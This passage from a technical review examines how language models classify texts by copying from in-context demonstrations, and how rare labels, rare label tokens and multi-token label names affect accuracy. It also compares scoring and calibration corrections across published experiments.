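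$$s(y) = \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} a_i$$

where $y_i$ is the label of demonstration $i$ and $a_i$ is the share of attention that it receives. Suppose a customer writes that a new card has not come. If the demonstrations labelled "card arrival" receive 0.5 of the attention between them and those labelled "card delivery estimate" receive 0.3, the model answers "card arrival". It does not have to work out what separates the two intents. A fine-tuned classifier does something different, because training condenses all the examples into a rule, stored in its weights, that it then applies to every message.

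BM25 helps less as demonstrations are added, which fits this account. On Banking77, choosing the most similar messages instead of random ones raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one demonstration and by 4.9 points with 1,500. One random demonstration hardly ever has the right label, but 1,500 include about 19 for each intent, so the prompt will usually contain a similar message that the model can find without BM25. However, a model that derived a general rule from its demonstrations would also depend less on their selection as their number grew, so this result alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

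Models can copy a label in the simplest case, when the prompt already contains the test message with its correct label. When Bertsch and colleagues tested this, the three Llama 2 models labeled about 98% to 99% of the test messages correctly with the longest prompts tried.

### Cutting the links between demonstrations

A test with restricted attention comes closer to separating copying from rule-building. Normally, a model's representation of each demonstration can draw on all the demonstrations before it. Bertsch and colleagues divided 500 Banking77 demonstrations into blocks of 50 and let each demonstration draw only on earlier ones in its own block, on the two blocks before it and on the first block of the prompt, which models tend to need to anchor their attention. The model could still attend to all 500 demonstrations when classifying the new message.

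The cuts lowered accuracy only from 80.0% to 77.5%. They should have lowered it more if the model had been building up a rule as it read, with each demonstration refining what it had learned from earlier ones. Adding more blocks of the same size raised accuracy considerably, even though each demonstration had no more context than before.

However, some context is essential. Accuracy was 18.7% when each demonstration could draw only on its own block of 50, and close to zero when the extra links were restored but each block had fewer than ten demonstrations. Sorting demonstrations by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points, which also suggests that context matters, since pure copying should work equally well in any order.

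The test also restricts the model less than it may seem to, because with blocks of 50, the last demonstration can still draw directly on up to 199 others. Information can travel further as it passes through the model's layers, and the new message can combine evidence from the whole prompt. The result therefore shows that the model doesn't need direct links between distant demonstrations, but it doesn't show that the model copies from only a few of them. Zou and colleagues object that the comparison may be biased because block attention gives access to more demonstrations. This is a fair concern when comparing one block with many, but it doesn't apply to the drop from 80.0% to 77.5%, because both versions had the same 500 demonstrations.

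### Removing the most similar demonstrations

Zou and colleagues changed the demonstrations instead of the model's attention. For each test message, they kept only the 10% of demonstrations most similar to it. On Banking77 and Clinic-150, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B did almost as well with these as with the full set, especially in long prompts. Removing only that 10% made both models much worse at every prompt length.

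Missing labels could also explain the second result. A Banking77 prompt of 64,000 tokens holds about 2,700 demonstrations, or 35 per intent. Removing the 270 most similar ones could easily remove every example of the right intent, and the model would then do badly whatever its method. Zou and colleagues therefore also tested replacing each similar demonstration with a very dissimilar one with the same label. Accuracy fell less than before, so missing labels did explain part of the original loss, but it still fell more on classification than on the other kinds of task. This is the best evidence for copying, because the labels in the prompt stayed the same and only the resemblance changed.

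The same habit could be a weakness when similar texts need different answers. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* compared the most similar demonstrations with the least similar ones, using Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 models. The similar demonstrations were consistently better on Banking77 but worse on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories. The apparent reason is that two problems can be worded alike but need different methods. Requests with different intents can also be worded alike. A customer who has found a lost card writes much like one who has just lost it, so the nearest demonstrations may all carry the wrong label.

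This may help explain a result that seems to contradict the rest. In experiments by Upasani and colleagues, choosing demonstrations by similarity worked very well with few demonstrations but badly with many. When they took the most similar messages from each intent, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 83.4% with one per intent and 67.4% with 70. They attribute the decline to redundancy. The method may also hurt accuracy by filling the prompt with the most confusable examples of all 76 wrong intents, which compete with the right one for attention. BM25 adds fewer such examples to a long prompt, because Bertsch and colleagues used random demonstrations once it ran out of messages that shared words with the new one.

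### What copying means for rare labels

If the model mainly copies from its demonstrations, it has nothing to copy for a label that none of them show. A label that makes up a share $p$ of the data is missing from a random draw of $N$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^N$. With 2,000 demonstrations, a label that applies to one text in 1,000 is missing from about 14% of prompts, and one that applies to one text in 10,000 is missing from about 82%. Longer prompts therefore help with the more common label much sooner than with the rarer one.

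A single demonstration may not be enough either, because in the simplified formula attention adds up over all of a label's demonstrations. Suppose the only example of a tail label closely resembles the new message and receives 0.10 of the attention. If a head label has 40 loosely similar examples that each receive 0.005, its total is 0.20 and it wins. The example shows that many loose matches could outweigh a close one, although a real model can weight close matches more sharply than this.

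None of the large experiments measured this effect. Clinic-150 is balanced apart from its "out of scope" label. Bertsch and colleagues calculated macro-F1 as well as accuracy and found very similar trends. That is reassuring for moderately uneven data, but it is weak evidence about labels with one or two examples. Upasani and colleagues found that drawing demonstrations from the whole dataset gave better accuracy than taking an equal number from each intent. They warn that the advantage may come partly from frequent intents, and they did not calculate macro-F1, so drawing from the whole dataset could have improved overall accuracy while making results on rare intents worse.

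Research on uneven demonstrations in general suggests that in-context learning can suffer from imbalance and still suffer less than a trained classifier. *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that drawing demonstrations from long-tailed data significantly reduced accuracy across various tasks and selection methods, and that the usual ways of rebalancing training data did not solve the problem. *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023) compared in-context learning with supervised training. Supervised training lost up to 15% when the labels became highly uneven, and in-context learning beat it at medium and high imbalance on all three models tested.

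The number of labels seems to matter. Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?*, varied the mix of labels in the prompt, sometimes leaving some labels out. With task instructions, Falcon-40B stayed within 10% of its best F1 score in 91% and 100% of the mixes on two yes-or-no tasks, but in only 53% on a three-label task about tweets on a COVID-19 conspiracy theory. Without instructions, the three figures were 55%, 73% and 33%. The decline with a third label is not encouraging for classification with 151 labels, though three is far fewer. The benefit of instructions suggests that a model is less prone to copying labels from the prompt when the prompt also explains the task.

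### When demonstrated labels override meaning

Leaving a label out of the demonstrations can steer a model away from that label. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave small base models eight short descriptions of animals with labels such as "dog" and "cat", then a new description to label. In one experiment, Liu replaced the real labels with five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex". Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog", even when the description plainly fitted a dog.

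That could be reasonable behaviour, because a person might also conclude that the task was to answer in nonsense words. An experiment with four real labels, "dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish", is closer to ordinary classification. Liu gave the models correct examples of the other three animals but none of dogs. Pythia-1B's accuracy on dog descriptions fell from 80% with no demonstrations to 1% with these, and Llama-3.2-1B's fell from 95% to 44%.

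Liu concludes that models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of possible answers. The four-label results support a weaker claim, that models strongly tend to repeat what is in the prompt but still take meaning into account. Qwen3-8B, the largest model tested, gave the missing label a probability of 41%, half of what it gave when the demonstrations included all four labels.

The correct answer seems to be present inside the model even when its output is wrong. Liu gave Llama-3.2-1B eight demonstrations, all labelled "cat", and then read its provisional answer to descriptions of dogs at each of its 16 layers. The provisional answer was right nearly 100% of the time in the middle layers, but never by layer 14. Replacing the output of five attention layers with their output from a prompt with balanced labels restored 89% of the correct answer's lost probability.

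With seven demonstrations labelled "cat", a single correct "dog" demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% if it came last and had no effect if it came first. Liu therefore suggests ending every prompt with a correctly labelled example that differs from the others. This is easy with two labels, but with 151 only one of them can come last, and putting a tail label there might lead the model to overuse it.

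These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, no more than four labels and mostly eight demonstrations, so the size of the effect in a long Clinic-150 prompt is unknown. Training models to follow instructions may also weaken the effect. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the usual chat format reduced the loss from one-sided demonstrations to 18 points, though the format affected a Qwen model differently and less predictably.

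## Copying and labelling with tokens that are rare in the training corpus

Rare label tokens could lower accuracy if a model copies them from its prompt less reliably than common ones. Testing this on real label sets is hard, because a label with an unusual name usually also refers to something unfamiliar, and either could cause the errors. Niu and colleagues therefore tested models on sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of the world doesn't help. They used ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. Pythia's developers published copies of each model saved at many points during training, so researchers can see when an ability appears.

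### Copying from a random sequence

One prompt is "Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids node". It consists of a five-token pattern, the filler "Yolk yes", and the first four tokens of the pattern again. The correct next token is "struction". A model is very unlikely to have seen this sequence in training, so it has to find the earlier occurrence and copy the token that followed. Each setting had 1,000 such prompts, and an answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right token a higher probability than any other token in its vocabulary.

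Copying ordinary words is easy for all but the smallest models. When ten tokens preceded the target and ten filler tokens separated the two occurrences, every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters was right 98.6% to 99.9% of the time. The 160-million-parameter model was right 51.8% of the time, and the 70-million-parameter model 4.8%. All four Llama models scored 100%.

A shorter cue makes copying harder. With ten filler tokens, Pythia-12B was right 82.2% of the time when one token preceded the target, 97.6% with two tokens and 99.6% with five. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.0% with one token, but its instruction-tuned version scored only 39.6% with one token and 96.9% with two. Instruction tuning may have lowered the one-token score by making the model less likely to continue a pattern from little evidence.

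Niu and colleagues also inserted random tokens into the pattern, different ones each time it occurred. This is closer to classification, where a new message resembles a demonstration but doesn't repeat it exactly. Inserting ten tokens lowered Pythia-12B's score from 99.9% to 70.7% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 100% to 93.7%.

### The effect of rarer tokens

Niu and colleagues used each token's number in the vocabulary as a stand-in for its rarity. They divided Pythia's vocabulary into about 50 bands of 1,000 tokens and built copying prompts from one band at a time. Accuracy fell as the numbers rose, with a correlation of −0.76 for Pythia-12B and −0.70 for Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. For the Llama models, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to −0.94 over the first 100,000 tokens. Accuracy then dropped sharply at the start of Llama's 28,000 additional tokens for languages other than English.

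A correlation measures how consistently accuracy declines, not how steeply. The correlation of −0.76 means that a band's position accounts for about 58% of the variation in accuracy between bands, but it could be the same whether accuracy fell from 99% to 97% or from 99% to 60%. The trend is therefore well established, but a developer cannot use these figures to estimate how many errors to expect from a rare label token.

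Pythia models did better on ordinary words than on any of the bands, even the one with the lowest numbers, whose tokens should be among the most frequent. Rarity cannot explain that difference. The ordinary words were whole words from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English, whereas the bands also contain word fragments and other odd strings. The kind of token evidently matters too, and if the later bands contain more odd strings, that could account for part of the decline.

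A token's number is also an imperfect stand-in for its frequency. A fragment that joins the vocabulary early gets a low number, which makes it look frequent, even if longer tokens later absorb nearly all its occurrences. Such errors would normally weaken a correlation, so the true link with frequency may be stronger than the reported one.

### More training and larger models

The gap between common and rare tokens is widest when copying first appears. At step 512 of training, Pythia-12B was still almost always wrong, and its few correct answers all involved tokens from the most frequent bands. By step 1,000 it could copy to some extent, but did much better on frequent tokens. The difference shrank between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Averaged over the larger models, the strength of the correlation fell from about 0.95 at step 1,000 to about 0.7 at step 20,000, where it stayed until training ended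 at step 143,000.

The gaps were similar in all Pythia models from 410 million parameters upward. Niu and colleagues conclude that the gap is fundamental and that scaling is unlikely to close it. Their evidence supports this for the Pythia family, but all of those models were trained on the same amount of text, and a much larger training corpus would contain many more occurrences of the rare tokens. The Llama results show that a trend remains in newer models, but they don't show how large the gap is.

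### A labelling task made of random tokens

To classify an input, the model must choose which label to copy as well as copy it. Niu and colleagues also built a task for this. Each demonstration is a short random sequence followed by an arrow and a label, as in "40 ids node -> gluten". Certain tokens signal a certain label, and the rest are irrelevant. Here "ids" might signal "gluten", which the model could infer from another demonstration that contains "ids" and has the same label. The labels are random words, so the model can't use their meaning to choose the right one.

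The table shows the accuracy of Pythia-12B, in percent, when one token in each sequence signals the label.

| Labels | Random guessing | No irrelevant tokens | 1 irrelevant token | 5 irrelevant tokens | 10 irrelevant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 99.5 | 90.8 | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 99.5 | 90.4 | 48.2 | 38.5 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 98.4 | 87.4 | 42.3 | 31.6 |

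Irrelevant tokens cause most of the drop in accuracy. Adding labels also lowers accuracy, but mainly because a guess is then less likely to be right. With ten irrelevant tokens, the model's accuracy was 20% of the way from chance to a perfect score when there were two labels, and 14% when there were five. With one irrelevant token, it was 84% of the way in both cases. Llama 3.1 8B was somewhat more accurate but showed the same pattern. With ten irrelevant tokens, it scored 63.3% on two labels and 35.2% on five.

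In Niu and colleagues' full results, the larger models were more accurate when more tokens signalled a label, although the researchers write that this also lowers accuracy. With five labels and five irrelevant tokens, raising the number of signal tokens from one to five increased Pythia-12B's accuracy from 42.3% to 88.6% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 56.0% to 99.7%. This may be because each sequence then contains more evidence for its label. Customer messages are similar, since several words in a message usually point to the same intent.

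Niu and colleagues showed that rare tokens are harder to copy and that irrelevant tokens make labelling harder. Their labelling task had at most five labels, and they did not vary the rarity of its tokens, so they did not show that a model labels less accurately when its labels are rare.

### Induction heads and undertrained vectors

The best-known account of copying involves attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit that completes the sequence A B … A with B. One head records, at the position of B, that the preceding token was A. When A appears again, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the position with that record and raises the probability of B. Olsson and colleagues held that this works "regardless of what A and B are".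 The decline in copying for rarer tokens shows that the real circuit is less general.

Rare tokens could weaken it because the model has had less practice with them. Each token has an input vector, which represents it when it appears in the prompt, and an output vector, which determines its score as a possible next token. Suppose the model's state at some position is $h$ and the output vector of token $j$ is $w_j$, so that the token's raw score is $w_j \cdot h$. In the simplest form of training, each position changes $w_j$ in proportion to

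$$(c_j - p_j)\,h$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if $j$ is the correct next token and 0 if it isn't, and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gave it. A token that is correct once in a million positions gets one large push towards the state in which it belongs and 999,999 pushes away from other states, nearly all of them tiny. Its input vector learns only from texts in which the token occurs. If the vectors of A are poor, the induction head may fail to find the earlier occurrence. If those of B are poor, it may find the right place but raise the wrong score or raise the right one too little. Niu and colleagues did not determine which of these steps fails.

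How much induction heads matter for classification is also uncertain. Niu and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that learning from demonstrations depends mainly on a different kind of head, which represents the task as a whole. Those heads begin as induction heads and change during training, so the two accounts are related, but a weakness in plain copying may not fully carry over to classification.

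The extreme case of a rare token is one the model has never seen. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) replaced the input vectors of words with random numbers, which removes everything the model has learned about them. They used sentences such as "the gluck is wug", in which the structure alone shows that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. A small classifier then predicted the part of speech from the internal representations of versions of BERT. Its accuracy rose early in BERT's training but had fallen to chance by the end. Anand and colleagues saw a similar decline in Pythia-1.4B.

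At the end of its training, that same Pythia model could copy ordinary words 98.7% of the time, so it had lost only the ability to handle tokens whose vectors carry no information. Anand and colleagues place rare tokens between familiar and random ones. They also found that BERT kept using context for rare words longer than for frequent ones. They suggest that this is because frequent words receive far more updates, which let the model rely on a word's vector and ignore the sentence around it.

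Anand and colleagues provide the best evidence that the weakness with rare tokens is avoidable. In a small artificial language with 10,000 words, some much more frequent than others, ordinary training produced poor results on the rarest words. When they repeatedly reset the word vectors during the early part of training, the rest of the model had to learn a method that didn't depend on those vectors, and accuracy on the rarest words became almost perfect. The model still used memorised knowledge for frequent words. Results from an artificial language may not carry over to commercial models, though Anand and colleagues also got some of the effect by fine-tuning GPT-2 on a simple logic task.

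### Label words with a low starting probability

Even a token with good vectors may start at a disadvantage, because the model usually gives it a low probability. Suppose copying multiplies the odds of the copied token by 1,000. A token that had a probability of 1% then rises to 91%, but one that had a probability of 1 in 100,000 rises only to 1%, so the model is still unlikely to output it.

In *Knowledgeable In-Context Tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) directly tested how the frequency of label words affects GPT-2's accuracy. They used AGNews, a collection of news stories on four topics, and TREC, a set of questions sorted by the kind of answer they need. For each training text, they recorded GPT-2's five most probable words for the label's position, then counted how often each word came up. They grouped the words by frequency and took the labels from one group at a time, with four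 demonstrations per category in each prompt. Two candidate words for each of the four news topics give 16 possible sets of labels, and they averaged accuracy over all 16.

Accuracy depended heavily on which group the labels came from. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards words that are common in the training corpus, but they counted GPT-2's predictions rather than occurrences in the corpus. A word that GPT-2 often predicts after a news story is likely to be a fitting name for a topic as well as a common word. The experiment therefore shows that labels that GPT-2 is already likely to predict work better, perhaps partly because they describe the texts better. A cleaner test would give each category several synonymous names with the same number of tokens and count how often those tokens occur in a public corpus.

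A developer can correct for the bias without retraining the model. Wang and colleagues divide the probability of each label word by its average probability in other contexts:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{v} \frac{p(v \mid \text{prompt})}{P(v)}$$

Suppose a prompt gives "World" a probability of 0.30 and "Technology" 0.20, but their average probabilities are 0.10 and 0.02. Dividing each probability by its average gives 3 and 10, so the corrected answer is "Technology". This correction noticeably improved the system's accuracy and worked better than an older method that estimates the averages from an empty input such as "N/A".

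Dividing a label word's probability by its average probability is harder to use on a large label set. Wang and colleagues discard words whose average probability falls below a threshold, which is sensible when a category has several possible names. But if a tail label has only one name, discarding that name means the label is never assigned. Keeping it means dividing by a very small average, so a slight error in estimating that average can change the answer.

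### Earlier work on arithmetic and facts

Much of the suspicion about rare tokens comes from studies of other tasks. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) compared how often numbers occur in The Pile with the accuracy of models trained on it. With two worked examples in the prompt, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J got 35.9% of problems right when multiplying numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number in the problem was among the most frequent tenth than when it was among the least frequent tenth. For addition, its overall accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points.

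Frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so frequency probably doesn't account for the whole gap. But GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 24 and 23, which are nearly the same size. Even the rarest numbers in the test occurred millions of times in the corpus, so a model can do worse on a common token than on more common ones.

Frequency in the training corpus made very little difference in one of Razeghi and colleagues' tasks, converting decades to years, where GPT-J was nearly perfect with eight examples. The answer is the original number with a zero added, so the model can copy most of it from the question. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal and colleagues, 2022) reported that models answer factual questions more accurately when more training documents mention both the subject of the question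 and the answer. Those questions require the model to supply the answer from memory. A classifier whose prompt lists the labels doesn't have to remember them, so it should be less sensitive to frequency than these studies suggest.

### Evidence that copying can make up for rarity

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman report similar evidence in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (August 2026). They compared the predictions of OLMo-2 1B with those of the much larger OLMo-2 13B, which stood in for the true probabilities, at 51.2 million positions in ordinary text. To estimate how rare a context was, they counted how many other contexts had a similar internal representation in the larger model. The small model generally did worse on rare contexts, but it agreed closely with the large one on many of them. In the examples they examined, the last few tokens had already appeared earlier in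 the text, followed by the same continuation, so an induction head would be enough to predict it.

This result is encouraging for labels that appear in the prompt, but it doesn't show that models copy rare tokens well, because a rare context can consist entirely of common tokens. The estimate of rarity is also least reliable for rare contexts, which matter most here. On artificial data with known frequencies, its correlation with the true values was 0.86 when frequent contexts dominated the calculation, but only 0.30 when every distinct context counted equally.

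The main finding of Zucchet and colleagues, which is less encouraging for large label sets, is that among about equally rare contexts, the small model did worse on those with more plausible continuations. They calculate that storing a context with $k$ equally likely continuations takes about $k$ times as much model capacity as storing one with a single continuation. A prompt that repeats an earlier sequence has one obvious continuation, but a message that could fit any of six intents has several. However, they measured how well a model learns the full probability distribution, and a classifier only needs to rank the right label first.

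Rare tokens may help a model learn to use its prompt. Han, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, searched the training corpus of OPT-6.7B for passages that would change the model in the same direction as training on classification with demonstrations. They selected fewer than 2,000 passages for each of six tasks and briefly trained the model further on them. On a spam-detection task, accuracy with demonstrations rose from 45.1% to 64.7%, compared with 46.6% after training on the same amount of randomly chosen text. Accuracy without demonstrations barely changed on most tasks, so the passages seem to have specifically improved the model's use of demonstrations.

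The selected passages were no closer to the tasks in subject matter than random ones, but they contained relatively more rare tokens. Han and colleagues measured this by fitting the curve

$$f(r) \propto r^{-s}$$

to each passage, where $f(r)$ is the frequency of its $r$-th most common token. If $s$ is 1, the tenth most common token occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. If $s$ is 0.8, it occurs about a sixth as often, so more of the passage consists of less common tokens. The value of $s$ was significantly lower in the selected passages for all six tasks. Since Han and colleagues fitted the curve within single passages, a low value indicates a varied vocabulary and not necessarily tokens that are rare in the whole corpus. They also stress that the link is a correlation. It would be compatible with the copying results in any case, because text that is hard to predict from memory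 could teach a model to look back at its context, even if it then copies rare tokens less well than common ones.

### From random tokens to real label names

Rare tokens can explain very little of the failure on most of the label sets discussed so far, because the label names consist of everyday words. Pythia-12B copied ordinary words almost without error when the cue was long enough, so copying failures cannot account for the gap of tens of points between some language models and trained classifiers on such data.

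Replacing label names with letters made classification worse in Cook and Song's tests. Letters remove rare tokens from the labels, so the change should have helped if rare tokens were a major problem. However, the label sets mostly had ordinary names, so letters might still help where names are obscure.

When a label's name does contain rare tokens, the model is probably most likely to go wrong on the first one. Once it has begun to write a listed label, the tokens already produced cue the rest, and copying improved greatly when the cue grew from one token to two. At the first token, the model has to choose between labels, and a low starting probability can change which one it picks. Demonstrations reduce this disadvantage. In Liu's experiments, eight demonstrations were enough to make small models favour nonsense words such as "vex" over "dog", although nothing in the models' training could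 have made those words likely labels.

To apply a real label, a model must connect the label's meaning with the text, and it may know little about what a name refers to if it has seldom seen that name. This knowledge is related to how often the concept appears in the training data, which researchers have measured for objects in image captions, or to how often the code appears when the labels are medical billing codes. Niu and colleagues deliberately excluded this knowledge by using random tokens, so their results may understate the difficulty of a label like "Polycythemia Vera", which a model can copy perfectly from a list but still fail to recognise in a patient's record.

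## Scoring label names that are several tokens long

The length of a label's name can determine whether it is chosen, even if the model can copy every label perfectly. Suppose a one-token label has a probability of 0.08 and each token of a four-token label has a probability of 0.5. Label scoring multiplies the four probabilities to get 0.0625, so the short label scores higher, even though each token of the long one is much more probable.

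The usual remedy is to average over the tokens. For a label $y$ with $n$ tokens and a prompt $x$, a program takes the $n$-th root of the product, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\bar{P}(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)^{1/n}$$

The long label now scores 0.5 and the short one still scores 0.08, so the order reverses.

Averaging causes the opposite error when a name has a predictable ending. Suppose that, for a text about headaches, a model assigns "Health" a probability of 0.08 and "Business" 0.01. After "Business", the tokens "&" and "Finance" are nearly certain, at 0.98 each. The product for "Business & Finance" is 0.0096, well below 0.08, but the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.21, so the wrong label wins. The last two tokens raise the average even though they carry no information about the text.

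Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found both errors when Llama 3.1 8B sorted texts from the Yahoo dataset into ten topics. With products, the model chose "Health" and "Sports" far too often. With averages, it overused names whose later tokens were easy to predict from the earlier ones, such as "Business & Finance". They call this label length bias. Across their eight datasets, products made the model choose the shortest labels more than three times as often as those labels were correct.

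Online shops run into the same problem when a language model recommends a product by generating its name. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, studied catalogues of 2,414 to 11,758 products and found that products of probabilities favoured short names and averages favoured long ones. Their solution is to weight each token by how much of a choice it involves. If $V_i$ is the set of tokens that could validly come at step $i$, the score is

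$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_i \log_2 |V_i| \, \log P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})}{\sum_i \log_2 |V_i|}$$

A token with no valid alternative has a weight of $\log_2 1 = 0$ and drops out. On toys, this weighting raised a score for how high the right item ranks in the top five from 0.0130 to 0.0195. The model, Llama 3.2 3B, had already been fine-tuned on purchase histories, so training on the task had not removed the bias. *Decoding Matters* (2024) had named such forced tokens "ghost tokens" and proposed returning to plain products of token probabilities, which keeps the preference for short names.

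### Dividing by a baseline

A name can also start with an advantage whatever the text, which Wang and colleagues corrected for in single words by dividing by an average probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's correction, published in November 2025, deals with this and with length together. It first computes the average token probability of each label, as above. It then replaces the text with five inputs that have no content, including an empty string, "N/A" and "Lorem ipsum", and averages each label's scores over them. Finally, it divides the first number by the second:

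$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{\bar{P}(y \mid x)}{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \bar{P}(y \mid e_j)}$$

Here $e_j$ is the prompt with the $j$-th empty input. In the headache example, suppose the empty inputs give "Health" a score of 0.02 and "Business & Finance" the same 0.21 as before. The ratios are then 4 for "Health" and 1 for "Business & Finance", so "Health" ranks first.

The tests of the correction covered Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-J, on datasets with 4 to 150 labels. The zero-shot prompts contained only the text and the word "Label:", with no instructions or list of labels. The table shows macro-F1 for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. Many papers spell the name of the Clinic-150 dataset CLINC150.

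| Scoring method | Banking77 | Clinic-150 | Mean of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 34.2 | 25.4 | 30.6 |
| Average per token | 26.5 | 25.4 | 24.9 |
| Product divided by baseline | 0.0 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| Average divided by baseline (the correction) | 41.5 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
| Free generation, then nearest label | 47.2 | 55.9 | 40.4 |

The correction raised the mean score of all five models by 10.7 to 16.1 points over the product. With products, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 32.0%, barely more than the 8-billion one, so scale helped little. The gains were smaller on Banking77, where the correction added at most 9.6 points and lowered Mistral's score by 1.1.

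The third row is contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021 for labels of one token. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extended it to whole names, where it failed because a name's score is a product of ratios, one per token. Suppose a customer's message makes each token of a wrong four-token label twice as likely as an empty input would, and makes the right one-token label ten times as likely. The wrong label scores 2⁴, or 16, and beats the right label's 10. Averaging over tokens would give scores of 2 and 10, so the right label would win. Without averaging, the longest names win almost regardless of the text. The score of 0.0% on Banking77 is about what a classifier would get by giving every message the same label.

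Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compared all four scoring rules on a text that praises a product that "completely changed my life". The right label is "very positive", but they added a deliberately absurd option, the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, to the five sentiment labels. Multiplying the token probabilities gave the highest score to "positive", which is one token shorter than the right answer. Averaging them favored the Dickens passage, because the model can predict nearly every word of it. Contextual calibration also favored the passage, with a probability of 0.99. Only the correction scored "very positive" highest.

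The correction can dilute evidence by averaging over tokens that were nearly certain anyway. Suppose a text about a merger makes "Business" eight times as likely as an empty input does, but "&" and "Finance" are nearly certain to follow in both cases. The three ratios are then 8, 1 and 1, and their geometric mean is only 2. Leaving out the nearly certain tokens would keep the ratio at 8. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense did not try leaving them out when applying the correction, though they report that the correction's choices closely matched the true mix of short and long labels.

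### The baseline that writes freely

The last row of the table shows the method that Milios and colleagues used, without its retriever. With Llama 3.1 8B, it beat the correction on both intent datasets. It did so with three of the five models on Banking77, though by about a point or less with two of them, and with only one model on Clinic-150. With Mistral, it scored 18.1% on Clinic-150, against 36.6% for the correction.

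A model that hasn't seen the label set doesn't know which wording to use. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) describes how several phrases can express the same answer and split the probability between them. A model might give most of its probability to "card not delivered" and little to the actual Banking77 label, "card arrival". Label scoring ignores every phrase outside the set, so "card arrival" could lose to a wrong label whose wording is more natural. Free generation can do well here because the model can answer in its own words, and matching that answer to the nearest label recovers the meaning.

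With five demonstrations and the correction, Llama 3.1 8B reached 59.5% on Banking77 and 73.1% on Clinic-150. Free generation reached 47.5% and 52.3%, even though it had the advantage of demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the message. But on two datasets with only four and five labels, where the demonstrations could show every label, the correction scored 5.8 and 4.1 points lower than the product. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the correction helps when the prompt leaves the label set incomplete or unclear.

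### When the prompt lists the labels

In November 2026, Cook and Song compared scoring rules using prompts that describe the task and list every label. They tested the product, the average, and a milder adjustment from Google's translation system, which divides the logarithm of the product by $((5+n)/6)^{0.6}$. They also applied each rule to only the decision tokens, which have at least one valid alternative. All six versions had the same mean accuracy, 72.3%.

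This seems to contradict the 2025 results, where the choice of rule moved scores by tens of points, but the prompts differed. The two studies can be roughly compared because they share four datasets and one model, Qwen2.5 7B. In the 2025 results, without a list of labels, the model's macro-F1 on those datasets averages 24.8% with products and 37.8% with the correction. In Cook and Song's tests, it averaged 66.7% on five datasets with either products or averages, so it must have averaged at least 58% on the shared four, even if it was perfect on the fifth. The test samples differ, as do the label names in one dataset, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points. Describing the task and listing the labels evidently raised this model's macro-F1 more than correcting its scores did.

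A list of the labels probably makes the scoring rules agree because the model can copy each name from it. The tokens after the first are then almost certain, so a long name loses very little probability. The model also tends to concentrate its probability on one label. If "Health" has 0.90 and "Business" has 0.01, averaging raises "Business & Finance" only to about 0.2, and "Health" still wins.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) supports this reading with tests of six models, including GPT-3 and FLAN-T5, on multiple-choice questions. On one set of exam questions, listing the options in the prompt raised the total probability that the models gave them from 0% to 67% on average, even when the prompt left out the question itself. Dividing each option's probability by a baseline always improved accuracy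 when the prompt did not list the options, but generally made the two strongest models less accurate when it did.

So the two studies conflict very little. However, Cook and Song did not test division by a baseline, and their result cannot rule out that all six versions share a preference for familiar label names. Given Wiegreffe and colleagues' finding, this correction is unlikely to recover much in strong models, but their questions had four or five options, not 77.

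Averaging can still lower accuracy when the prompt lists the labels. When Cook and Song asked for the answer in JSON, averaging cut the accuracy of Gemma 4 E4B from 69.6% to 50.8%. Scoring only the decision tokens raised it to 71.3%, so the forced tokens must have caused the loss. With plain label names, averaging also lowered the accuracy of the very small Llama 3.2 1B from 22.0% to 18.2%.

### Confidence

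The scoring rule matters more if a developer wants to know how far to trust each answer. A classifier's probabilities are well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13.8 points with products, 32.8 with averages and 5.3 with averages over decision tokens. Accuracy was 75.1% or 75.2% in all three cases.

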